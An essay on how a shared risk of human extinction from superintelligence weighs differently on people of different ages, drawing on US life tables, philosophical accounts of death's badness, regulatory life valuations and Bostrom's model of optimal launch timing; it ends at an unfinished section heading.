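# Unequal stakes by age and life prospects in a shared risk of extinction from AI

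## The shared risk and how many years people have left

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, and a fair number of AI researchers think that building it could kill everyone. If that happened, everyone alive would die at roughly the same time, having faced the same probability of dying that way, but some would lose much more life than others. A newborn would lose a whole lifetime, while a 95-year-old would lose about three years. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might also produce medicine that lengthens lives, but that medicine would have to come soon to help people who are old now. So the young and the old have different stakes in how much of this risk the world takes and when.

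Suppose three people in the United States, aged 20, 50 and 80, each face a 10% chance of being killed by AI. Because the danger is extinction, AI will kill either all three or none of them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) simplifies the problem by treating the launch of superintelligence as a single event, after which the system either kills everyone or succeeds. He grants that the real transition would probably be more gradual, with ever more capable systems spreading through the economy, but he expects the reasoning to carry over. In this model, the extinction risk is the probability that the launch kills everyone alive, and it is the same for each person.

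### Where the 10% comes from

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, told the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026 that 10% seemed to him a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. He also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He has told CNN that people who put a number on this are making a wild guess.

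AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, got the same number from a survey of many more people. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of the replies went into the analysis. The researchers answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the median answer to the general question as 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean as 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which seems about right.

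These answers cover more than extinction as defined above. The survey question, which Kauk (2026) quotes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment could be catastrophic and still let the 80-year-old live out her remaining years. Each researcher's answer is therefore an upper limit on the chance they give to extinction alone, and we can't tell from the survey how much lower that chance is. The general question also sets no date, whereas Hinton was talking about the next ten years.

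The survey's results may also depend on who answered and how the questions were framed. The survey team believes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team used to find participants. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that their framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team asked about outcomes like extinction in four differently worded questions in 2023 and got similar answers, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth. This is decent evidence that the exact wording doesn't determine the result, but it does little to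 answer Dietterich's objection, because all four questions share the framing he criticized and people who dislike it may be the ones who don't reply.

The 10% figure gains little support from appearing in several places. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10.0%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human respondents in 2023. He thinks the models are likely repeating what people have written, including published expert polls, so their answers would add no independent evidence. Some people with direct experience of the leading laboratories give far higher numbers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, as SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

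All of these estimates are judgements, because we have no data on how often superintelligence kills the species that builds it. The 10% in the example is a round number from somewhere in the middle of a very wide range, so any conclusion that holds at 10% but fails at 2% or 40% deserves suspicion.

### What the life table measures

Unlike the risk of extinction from AI, people's ordinary risk of death can be estimated from millions of recorded deaths. The latest official figures for the United States are in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), which the National Center for Health Statistics published in August 2026.

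A life table follows an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns who face the death rates of a single year, here 2024, throughout their lives. For each age, it gives the mortality hazard, which is the probability of dying before the next birthday. Applying these hazards year after year shows how many of the 100,000 are still alive at each age. Remaining life expectancy at 20 is the total number of years the group lives after their twentieth birthday, divided by the number of people who reach it. In 2024 that was 5,911,788 years among 98,950 people, or an average of 59.7 years.

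| Age | Still alive, of 100,000 born | Chance of dying within the year | Average years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.55% | 79.0 |
| 20 | 98,950 | 0.07% | 59.7 |
| 50 | 93,763 | 0.39% | 32.0 |
| 65 | 84,133 | 1.27% | 19.7 |
| 80 | 58,997 | 4.62% | 9.4 |

An 80-year-old has 9.4 years left on average, even though life expectancy at birth is 79.0, because the average at birth includes everyone who dies young. The number of years left also varies widely among 80-year-olds. On these rates, 44% of them reach 90 and 17% reach 95.

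The chance of dying within a year changes with age much faster than the number of years left does. It is fairly high in the first year of life, drops to about 1 in 10,000 at age ten, and doesn't return to the newborn's level until the mid-fifties. It is roughly 1 in 1,400 for the 20-year-old, 1 in 257 for the 50-year-old, and 1 in 22 for the 80-year-old, which is about 65 times the 20-year-old's.

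One can calculate from the survivor counts in the same table how long it takes each of them to face a 10% risk of dying from ordinary causes. It takes the 20-year-old about 40 years, the 50-year-old about 15 years, and the 80-year-old a little over two years. A launch with a 10% extinction risk would therefore expose the youngest all at once to about four decades' worth of ordinary risk, and the oldest to about two years' worth.

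The table also shows that the three people face an equal risk only if the danger comes at a moment when all of them are alive, as they are at the assumed launch. Suppose instead that the danger is spread over the coming decade, and that Hinton's 10% is right. The chance of surviving ordinary causes for those ten years is 99% for the 20-year-old, 94% for the 50-year-old and 44% for the 80-year-old. If the danger fell at the very end of the decade, the 80-year-old's chance of dying from AI would be about 4%, because she would more likely than not be dead already.

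### How far to trust the years left

Arias and colleagues describe this type of table as a snapshot. It assumes that the death rates of 2024 will last for everyone's whole life. This matters little for the 80-year-old, since there is little time for the rates to change. For the 20-year-old, it means assuming no change in medicine or public safety for sixty years, which probably won't hold. Life expectancy at birth rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024 alone, with the fall in deaths from unintentional injuries contributing most. Rates can also get worse, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. If ordinary progress continues, the 20-year-old has more than 59.7 years to lose, and the table understates the gap between young and old.

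Age is also a rough guide to how long a particular person has left. At 20, American women have 62.1 years left and men 57.4. The differences between ethnic groups are larger. At 20, Asian Americans have 66.3 years left and American Indians and Alaska Natives 52.5. A 35-year-old Asian American has 51.7 years left, almost as many as a 20-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native. By 80 the difference between the two groups has shrunk to 0.6 years, but that figure is less certain because the statisticians had no reliable old-age records for either group and relied on a model. An argument that years left should affect a person's say over the risk would apply to two 20-year-olds with different life expectancies as well as to a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old.

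People outside the United States have fewer years left on average. Bostrom cites United Nations data that put world life expectancy at birth at roughly 73 years, six fewer than in the American table, and the median age at a little over 30. He subtracts the median age from the life expectancy and rounds down to give the average living person 40 more years. His timing models assume a constant mortality hazard before the launch, which works out at 2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left. That is about 35 times the hazard the American 20-year-old faces and a little over half of what the 80-year-old faces. Using a single average person is reasonable for asking what is good for everyone now alive taken together, but it can't show how their interests differ.

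### Whose lives count, and when to judge

The phrase "people now alive" reflects one side of an old dispute. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, which in this debate means those now alive. On this view, a couple who decide against having a third child have done nothing bad to that child, because there is no such child. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who might exist later, including those whose existence depends on the choice being made. Suppose the 20-year-old would have had a daughter in ten years. If the launch kills everyone, the daughter never exists, and on the impersonal view the loss includes her life and those of all the descendants she might have had.

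The choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views affects nearly everything else. On the impersonal view, the difference between having 59.7 years left and having 9.4 is tiny beside the whole future of humanity, and avoiding extinction matters most. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He says that individual risks of death stand out on the person-affecting view, and risks to the whole species on the impersonal one. Someone who holds the impersonal view can accept every figure in the life table and still reject what he concludes from it. Most of the conflict between young and old appears only when one considers just the people alive now.

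The three people's situations can also be judged either before or after the outcome is known. Before it is known (ex ante), they have the same chance of being killed but stand to lose very different numbers of years. Afterwards (ex post), either all three are dead, one of them at 20 and another at 80, or all three are alive and the risk has harmed none of them.

This raises the question of what each of the three stands to lose and gain at different levels of risk and on different timetables. The answer bears on two questions of fairness: whether people who face equal chances of death bear equal burdens, and whether the 20-year-old or the 80-year-old has the stronger claim on how much risk the world takes, and when.

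## What the same chance of death takes from the young and the old

A person's expected loss is the probability of death multiplied by the years she could otherwise expect to live. Using the 2024 life expectancies from Arias and colleagues, a 10% chance of death means an expected loss of 6.0 years for the 20-year-old (a tenth of 59.7), 3.2 years for the 50-year-old and 0.9 years for the 80-year-old. The 20-year-old's expected loss from the same launch is over six times the 80-year-old's.

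The 20-year-old's expected loss of 6.0 years is an average of two outcomes, a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing about sixty years. The average is still useful for comparing people. For example, the 80-year-old would have to face an extinction risk of about 64% for her expected loss to match the 20-year-old's at 10%.

The ratio between the three expected losses doesn't depend on the extinction risk being 10%. At a risk of 2% the losses are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 years, and at 40% they are 23.9, 12.8 and 3.8 years. The experts' disagreement about the size of the risk therefore matters very little for the comparison between ages, though it matters a lot for whether anyone should launch.

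All three lose the same share of the years they have left, a tenth, but a tenth of 59.7 years is much more life than a tenth of 9.4. It is odd to call two losses equal just because the person who loses less also had less to begin with.

### Healthy years and distant years

Counting years treats a year in pain at 88 as equal to a year in good health at 25. Health economists correct for this with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year by the person's health. The weights often come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Researchers turn the answers into an index on which 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

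The international comparison *Population norms for the EQ-5D-3L* gives average health scores by age group. In Germany, the average is 0.950 for people aged 18 to 24, 0.908 for those aged 45 to 54, and 0.771 for those aged 75 and over. Applying the German scores to the American life table leaves the 20-year-old with 53.2 quality-adjusted years, the 50-year-old with 26.9 and the 80-year-old with 7.3. Health weighting reduces the 20-year-old's stake by about a tenth and the 80-year-old's by over a fifth, so it widens the relative gap between them a little. Finnish scores would widen it further, because the average there for people aged 75 and over is only 0.573.

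These weights give a 20-year-old with a serious disability a lower score than a healthy 20-year-old, so on this measure she has less to lose if AI kills them both. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, a paper on how governments value the lives of the very young and the very old, note that QALYs have fallen out of favour in the United States because they implicitly penalise people with disabilities. Many disabled people would also reject the idea that their own lives are worth less to them. The weights change the comparison between 20 and 80 so little that it seems safer to leave them out.

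Discounting has a larger effect. Economists usually value a later benefit less than the same benefit now, often by 3% for each year of delay. At that rate, a year of life forty years away counts for about 0.31 of a year today. Applying this rate to the survivor counts in the life table gives the 20-year-old 27.3 discounted years left, the 50-year-old 19.8 and the 80-year-old 7.8.

| What death takes, multiplied by a 10% risk | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 | Age 20 relative to age 80 |
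| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 6.4 times |
| Years weighted by health | 5.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 7.3 times |
| Years discounted at 3% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.5 times |

It makes sense to discount future money because people can invest a dollar now and have more than a dollar later, but they can't invest a year of life. Some people care less about their distant future than about next year, and a discount rate may describe how a 20-year-old feels about being 75. But when she is 75, that year will matter to her as much as this one does now. It therefore seems better to read the discounted row as how much people of each age now care about their future, and the undiscounted row as what they would lose.

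### A 20-year-old with little time left

The 20-year-old's large stake comes from her prospects, and her date of birth is only a clue to those. Suppose that she has an illness that will kill her in about three years. Her expected loss from a 10% extinction risk is then 0.3 years, a third of the 80-year-old's. If the illness left her 9.4 years, the two would have the same stake despite the sixty years between them. (A successful launch might cure her, which gives her a reason to want it that most people of her age lack.)

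Smaller differences in prospects are very common. *Decomposing cross-country differences in quality adjusted life expectancy* reports that the number of quality-adjusted years people have left at age 20 ranges from 33 for men in Armenia to almost 61 for women in Japan. These figures also depend on the choice of health weights, which changes them by as much as 7.2 years for Armenian women. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but better weights seem very unlikely to close it.

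Weighting years by quality of life can also remove a gap. In England, life expectancy at birth is 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a guide to these measures, cites an English study that found a quality-adjusted life expectancy of 68.21 years for men and 68.24 for women. So at birth, English women stand to lose 3.7 more years than men, but almost no more quality-adjusted years.

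### Whether years lost are what makes a death bad

This arithmetic assumes that death is bad for a person because of the life it takes from her. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. Thomas Nagel set out its best-known modern version in his essay *Death* (1970). He argued that death is bad because we miss the good things more life would have brought, not because being dead is unpleasant. He compares Keats, who died in his twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Both will be dead forever, but Keats lost many years that Tolstoy had.

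Ben Bradley makes the account precise in *Well-Being and Death* (2009). He measures how bad a death is for someone as the value of the life she would have had if that death hadn't happened, minus the value of the life she in fact has. A newborn who would have had 79 good years loses all of them. The 20-year-old loses 59.7 and the 80-year-old 9.4. Bradley accepts that this makes the earliest death the worst.

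The main objection is that ranking the newborn's death as the greatest loss seems wrong. A newborn has no plans, no idea of its own future and no wish to see it. Many people think a 20-year-old loses more by dying than a newborn does, even though the newborn would have had almost twenty more years ahead. The deprivation account may also apply before birth. If a fetus is already the same individual as the later adult, its death takes even more life than the newborn's.

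Another difficulty is that the size of a loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. Jeff McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), imagines a young cavalry officer shot dead in a charge. If that bullet had missed, another soldier's bullet would have killed him a few seconds later. Did his death take forty years from him, or a few seconds? A failed launch raises a similar question. An 80-year-old who dies in one loses 9.4 years compared with a world in which nobody launched, but might lose many more compared with a world in which the launch succeeded. The expected losses above use the first comparison.

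McMahan takes a different view in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks how bad a death is for its victim depends on how much good the victim's future would have contained and how strongly the victim, at the time of death, was connected to the person who would have enjoyed it. Memory, intention, character and foresight make up this connection. Together, the two factors determine the strength of what McMahan calls the victim's time-relative interest in going on living. The 20-year-old has a strong interest because she remembers her past, expects her future and has begun to plan for it. A newborn has a huge future but hardly any psychological connection to it, so its interest is weaker.

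Multiplying the years each person would lose by the strength of their connection to their future changes the ranking. If the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old both have a connection of strength 1, the newborn's death is less bad than the 20-year-old's when the newborn's connection is below about 0.76, but less bad than the 80-year-old's only when it is below about 0.12. McMahan's view clearly ranks the death at 20 as the worst, but whether the newborn's or the 80-year-old's comes second depends on how weak one thinks an infant's connection is, and there's no agreed way to measure that.

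The view also applies to adults. A 20-year-old is probably less connected to herself at 78 than an 80-year-old is to herself at 82. If connections weaken over the decades, the 20-year-old's most distant years count for less now, and the gap between her and the 80-year-old shrinks. This is the best rationale for discounting later years, roughly as the table's discounted row does, without treating life as if it were money.

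The main objection to McMahan comes from comparing whole lives. Suppose parents could choose for their newborn between dying today and dying at 20. Every loving parent would choose 20, because the child would get twenty years of life and lose nothing by it. Yet on the time-relative view, the death at 20 is worse. A defender can answer that how bad a death is differs from how good a life is, and that the view concerns only what the victim has at stake when she dies. That answer works reasonably well for a launch, which happens at one moment, when each person is a particular age. It works less well for policies that affect when people die over their whole lives.

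Epicurus, a Greek philosopher writing around 300 BC, held that death is not bad for the person who dies, whatever their age. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he argues that good and bad consist in sensation and that death ends sensation. Death is absent while we exist, and once it has come we no longer exist, so there is never a time at which it harms us. On this view, a newborn, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old all lose nothing by dying.

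Nagel replies that things can be bad for people who never experience them as bad. If your friends despise you behind your back and you never find out, your life has still gone worse. The bigger problem for the Epicurean is that if a painless death is no misfortune for its victim, a person has no self-interested reason to avoid one, and almost nobody can believe that. Epicureans can usually add that a death is bad for the people it leaves behind. But extinction leaves nobody behind, so their argument implies that a sudden and painless end of humanity would harm no one. That looks more like a reason to reject the argument than a reason to relax about AI.

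| View | Death at 0 | Death at 20 | Death at 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deprivation account (Nagel, Bradley) | Worst | Second | Least bad |
| Time-relative interests (McMahan) | Less bad than at 20, with its rank against 80 unclear | Worst | Less bad than at 20 |
| Epicurus | Not bad for the victim | Not bad for the victim | Not bad for the victim |

Apart from Epicurus, these philosophers disagree mostly about the newborn. Their views all imply that death at 20 is worse for the victim than death at 80, provided that the 20-year-old has ordinary prospects. How much worse is less settled. Treating every future year alike makes it six times as bad, but someone who gives weight to connection with their future self should arrive at a lower figure.

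### What extinction takes besides years

When an 80-year-old dies an ordinary death, her children usually go on living, someone takes over the choir she ran, and the trees she planted keep growing. If AI kills everyone, she loses all of that along with the nine years she had left. Counting only the years she loses leaves out this difference between the two deaths.

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that this difference is very large. By "afterlife" he means the continued life of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their full natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would still be horrified, and that much of what they do would come to seem pointless. Someone looking for a cancer treatment that may take decades to find would have little reason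 to continue. He thinks writing, scholarship, politics and having children would also seem less worthwhile, and perhaps ordinary pleasures too.

Scheffler adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* because readers might suspect that they would only be grieving for people they know who would die in the collision. In this case nobody dies early, but everyone on Earth has become infertile and no more children will be born. James describes a world sunk in apathy, and Scheffler finds this believable. He concludes that in some respects the existence of people we'll never meet matters more to us than our own survival, since people manage to live confident lives knowing that they will die.

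Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about how people would react, and the philosophers who reply to him in the same book doubt parts of it. Harry Frankfurt points out that people value many things, such as friendship and music, for reasons unrelated to later generations. Susan Wolf suggests that people facing the end together might find good reasons to keep caring for one another. Both replies seem right about much of life, but they don't show that people would still value medical research, institutions and raising children, which are large parts of many people's lives.

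The people in Scheffler's stories know that the end is coming and have to live with it, whereas a failed launch might kill everyone with little warning, so no one would live through decades of apathy. If only experiences can be good or bad for a person, then such a launch harms each person only by taking her remaining years, because nobody would be around to mind that the choir had ended. If it can also be bad for a person that the things she worked for come to nothing, whether or not she finds out, then extinction adds a further loss for each of the three.

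Suppose that losing humanity's future is as bad for each person as losing some fixed number of years of her own life. If that number is 10, the 20-year-old's total loss is 69.7 years and the 80-year-old's is 19.4, so the ratio between them falls from 6.4 to 3.6. To bring the ratio down to 2, the number would have to be about 41. The difference between the two losses stays at about 50 years whatever the number is. So Scheffler's argument makes the two stakes more alike in proportion, but it reduces the difference in years only if the old care more than the young about what comes after them.

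An 80-year-old might feel strongly about a risk that threatens less than one expected year of her own life, because she may also care about her family's lives. Suppose that the three people are a grandmother, her daughter and her grandson, and that each counts a year of the others' lives as worth half a year of their own. At a 10% risk, the grandmother stands to lose 0.9 expected years of her own life plus half of the 9.2 that her daughter and grandson stand to lose, or about 5.5 in total. Counted the same way, the daughter stands to lose 6.7 and the grandson 8.0, so the grandson's stake is less than one and a half times his grandmother's. The three totals shouldn't be added together, since that would count the same lost years more than once.

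A count of the years lost leaves out people's projects. The 80-year-old has finished many of hers, and extinction wouldn't change the fact that she raised a daughter. The 20-year-old has barely started hers. The 50-year-old may have the most under way, such as a half-built business or half-raised children. Someone who thinks an interrupted project is worse than one never begun has some reason to rate the loss at 50 higher than the number of years lost would suggest.

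### What people pay for safety at different ages

Governments face a practical version of the same problem when they regulate dangers that fall mainly on the old or the young. Regulators in the United States estimate how much people would pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely, and mostly leave aside how bad each death is for its victim. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call the $5 million the value of a statistical life.

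Kniesner and Viscusi show that the value people place on safety rises until middle age and then declines, whereas it would fall steadily with age if it were proportional to the years protected. They use estimates from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. In 2022 dollars, the value of a statistical life is $6.1 million at 18, peaks at $14.3 million at 46, and is still $9.4 million at 62, where the data end. By this measure, 62-year-olds value a given reduction in risk more highly than 18-year-olds, although they have far fewer years to protect.

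Money probably explains the curve, which has roughly the same shape as people's earnings over their working lives. An 18-year-old on a low wage will accept a dangerous job for a modest bonus because she needs the money, so the size of the bonus is a poor measure of how much life she would lose in an accident.

Surveys can include people who don't work. In a 2011 survey summarized by Kniesner and Viscusi, Blomquist and colleagues asked American adults about a treatment that would lower the risk of dying from asthma. The value of a statistical life stayed between $6 million and $10 million from age 23 to 75. Among adults, it peaked at $9.4 million at age 66, then fell to $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92. An 85-year-old has about a third as many years left as a 66-year-old, but the value of her statistical life was about half as high. The value therefore starts to fall late in life,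 and it falls more slowly than the number of years left.

The same survey had parents answer for children with asthma. Their answers implied a value of $19.9 million for a four-year-old's life and less than $9 million for a 15-year-old's. Other surveys found no premium for children. In one by Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo in France (2018), parents valued risks to a child at 2.6 times the risk to themselves, but they also valued risks to the other adults in the household at 2.5 times. Studies of purchases such as car seats, bicycle helmets and safer cars give mixed results. Kniesner and Viscusi conclude that the evidence doesn't justify a higher value for children. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the American regulator of household goods, nevertheless proposed doubling the adult figure for children in 2023. Kniesner and Viscusi point out that, on the wage evidence, the value of a person's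 life would then drop by 75% on her eighteenth birthday.

These numbers don't show anyone's stake in a launch, because they come from tiny risks and the prices don't scale up. In the Congressional Research Service's example, a 10% risk is 10,000 times larger than the risk that people would pay $50 to avoid. Multiplying the $50 by 10,000 gives $500,000 each, which most people don't have. When someone dies from an ordinary risk, her savings also go to her heirs, which gives her a reason to hold some money back. Extinction leaves no heirs, so an old person who was saving for her grandchildren should be willing to spend nearly all of those savings to prevent it. Asthma surveys and wage studies would not measure this.

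### The senior discount

In 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried lowering the value it put on preventing the deaths of old people. President Bush had proposed the Clear Skies Act, which would have cut three kinds of pollution from power plants by about 70%. Most of the benefit the agency calculated came from preventing early deaths, about three quarters of them among people over 65.

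EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2002) contains two estimates. The main one valued every prevented death at about $6 million, whatever the person's age. The alternative started with $3.7 million, a figure based only on surveys, and cut it by 37% to $2.3 million for people over 70. The 37% came from British survey results that the economist Michael Jones-Lee published in 1989, in which a 70-year-old would pay 63% as much as a 40-year-old for the same reduction in risk. His 1993 results gave 92%. The agency said it chose the lower ratio to show the largest effect the adjustment could have.

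The alternative estimate cut the Act's benefits in 2010 from $44 billion to $6.3 billion. Most of this drop had causes other than the age adjustment, which became known as the senior discount, though critics tended to connect the two. The alternative estimate included 3,800 prevented deaths, compared with 6,400 in the main one. It also assumed that air pollution had shortened most of these lives by only five years, and by only six months for people with chronic lung disease, on the grounds that short-term pollution often kills people who are already seriously ill.

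Because of this assumption, the analysis that became notorious for undervaluing the old put a higher value on preventing an older person's death than a younger person's. The agency spread the $2.3 million over the ten years it assumed an older person had left, which gave $258,000 a year, and the $3.7 million over 35 years for a younger person, which gave $163,000 a year. It then multiplied both annual figures by the same five lost years. After adjustment for rising incomes, preventing a typical older person's death in 2010 was worth $1.4 million and preventing a younger person's was worth $0.88 million. Without the 37% cut, the older figure would have been about $2.2 million.

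Air pollution tends to kill the 80-year-olds whose hearts are already failing, while extinction from a failed launch would kill every 80-year-old, including those with fifteen good years ahead. The average of 9.4 years is therefore right for the launch, though it is too high for many deaths from pollution.

The public heard mostly that the government thought old people were worth 37% less. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, a critic of the administration called the adjustment a "cynical tool" for making life-saving rules look less valuable. Older people complained to the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, during her tour to hear their environmental concerns. She announced the end of the adjustment at the last stop, in Baltimore, on 7 May 2003. The agency's chief economist, Al McGartland, told the Los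 Angeles Times (2003) that the agency had dropped it because it was "objectionable at some fundamental level". Whitman said officials had never used it to set policy.

The evidence behind the adjustment had also proved weak. On 30 May John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to stop using it. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003) opposed the discount and traced it to a 1982 survey by Jones-Lee. Researchers at Resources for the Future, a Washington think tank, had looked for the same pattern in the United States and found no meaningful difference by age. Jones-Lee himself told the Miami Herald that he wouldn't defend the 1982 figure. Graham still wanted agencies to report benefits in life-years as well as lives, but with a higher value per year for old people. The Center replied that old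 people would still count for less, because they have fewer years left.

Critics attacked both the principle and the quality of the numbers, so it is hard to tell from this episode which one people objected to. McGartland's comment suggests it was the principle. But the idea came back about twenty years later with much less public attention. According to Kniesner and Viscusi, EPA's recent work on the cost of greenhouse gases divides the average value of a statistical life by the years a person of median age has left, which gives about $326,000 a year, and multiplies this by the years left at each age. That values a life at $18.6 million at age 20 and $2.8 million at 80. The method gives every remaining year the same value, so the ratio between the two ages, 6.6, is close to the 6.4 from the life table. This cut for the old is far steeper than the 37% that caused the outcry.

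Kniesner and Viscusi object that these figures are very different from what people pay, and they prefer a single value for all ages in most cases. With one value, the 10% risk counts as the same loss for the 20-year-old, the 50-year-old and the 80-year-old. That is a defensible way for a regulator to treat citizens equally when spending public money, but it isn't an estimate of how much each of them would lose.

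### Age weights in the burden of disease

International health researchers once gave years of life different weights according to age, rather than counting them all equally. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez did this in *The Global Burden of Disease* (1996), which compared the harm done by different diseases across the world. They measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend in poor health, with the latter weighted by severity. DALYs measure losses, unlike quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which measure gains.

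The weight of a year lived at age x was 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x). This gives zero at birth, 1.49 at 20, a peak of about 1.52 at 25, 1.12 at 50 and 0.54 at 80. Only years lived between the ages of about 9 and 55 counted for more than average. Murray had defended the weights in 1994 by pointing out that young children and old people depend on those in between, so an illness in middle life harms others besides the patient. He also stressed that everyone who lives a full life passes through every age, so the weights don't permanently favour one group of people.

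The weights more than double the gap among the three Americans. At a 10% risk, the expected loss becomes 6.6 weighted years for the 20-year-old, 2.5 for the 50-year-old and about 0.45 for the 80-year-old, so the youngest loses nearly 15 times as much as the oldest. The study also discounted future years at 3%. With both adjustments, a death at birth counts as a loss of about 33 DALYs and a death at 20 as about 35. Murray and Lopez therefore ranked the death at 20 as worse, as McMahan does, but for quite different reasons.

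Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson criticized the age weights in *Disability-adjusted life years: a critical review* (1997). They argued that if a year matters more because other people depend on the person living it, there's no reason to weight years only by age. A nurse would count for more than someone with no dependants, and few people would accept that in a measure of disease. The objection is strong, and even stronger when applied to extinction. Murray gave working adults higher weights because others suffer when they fall ill or die, but if everyone dies together, no dependants remain to suffer.

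After consulting philosophers and economists, Murray and colleagues removed both the age weights and the discounting from the study's next major revision, published in 2012. They wanted DALYs to measure only lost health, without judging whose health is more useful to others. Since then a lost year has counted the same at every age, and the death of a newborn has again counted as a greater loss than a death at 20.

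The study still departs from the deprivation account in one way. Its researchers calculate years lost from a single reference table for the whole world, with a high life expectancy at every age, so that a death in a poor country doesn't count for less than a death in a rich one. As a result, a 20-year-old who would have died of an illness within three years counts as losing the same six or seven decades as any other 20-year-old.

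## Why waiting costs the old more than the young

The expected losses above assume that the launch happens now. Delaying it would give safety researchers time to lower the extinction risk, but people who died of ordinary causes before the launch would get nothing from its success. Bostrom compares this to a heart patient who could put off a dangerous operation until a safer method is available, but might die of the disease while waiting. The 80-year-old is far more likely than the 20-year-old to die during a delay, so they would choose different launch dates even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

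### The best date for an average person

In his simplest timing model, Bostrom assumes that the world could launch superintelligence at any time from today. He then looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t | Years from now until launch | To be chosen |
| m0 | Mortality hazard before launch | 1/40, or 2.5% a year |
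| m1 | Mortality hazard after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year |
| p0 | Extinction risk if the launch happened today | From 1% to 99% |
| g | Share by which safety work cuts the risk each year | From 0% to 99% |
| r | The same cut as a continuous rate, −ln(1 − g) | 0.105 when g is 10% |

The value of m1, the yearly risk of death after success, is based on the assumption that success would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. At that level, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

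After t years, the extinction risk has fallen to p0 × e^(−r·t), and the chance that the average person is still alive is e^(−m0·t). Her expected remaining years, if the launch comes at t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−r·t)) / m1

The part before the plus sign is the years she can expect to live before the launch. The rest is her chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, multiplied by the 1,400 years that success would bring. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best date:

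t* = (1/r) × ln( p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) )

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay and the best date is today.

Suppose the extinction risk starts at 50% and each year falls by 10% of what remains. The expression inside the logarithm is then 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is 8.1 months, and with 5% it is zero.

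The best wait is short both when safety work is very fast and when it is very slow. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom gets 3.9 years if the risk halves every year, because most of the danger is gone by then. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best date is today, because a year's delay would kill more people than it saves. (One cell of his table is a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, and a reader pointed out that the formula gives 31.4.)

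Other assumptions change the 9.4 years less than one might expect. Discounting future years at 3% raises the figure to 11.3. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the figure falls to 6.7, and if life is ten times as good, it falls to 4.1. In the twice-as-good case, the figure rises to 8.4 if people also value each further year somewhat less than the one before.

The 2.5% hazard matters more, and it looks too high even for the world as a whole. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of roughly eight billion people. People have 40 years left on average, but fewer than one in forty die each year now because most of those deaths are decades away. If the hazard stayed at 0.8%, his formula would give a best wait of about 20 years. The best wait for everyone now alive is somewhere between 9 and 20 years, because their death rate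 will rise as they age.

### A rule for one person

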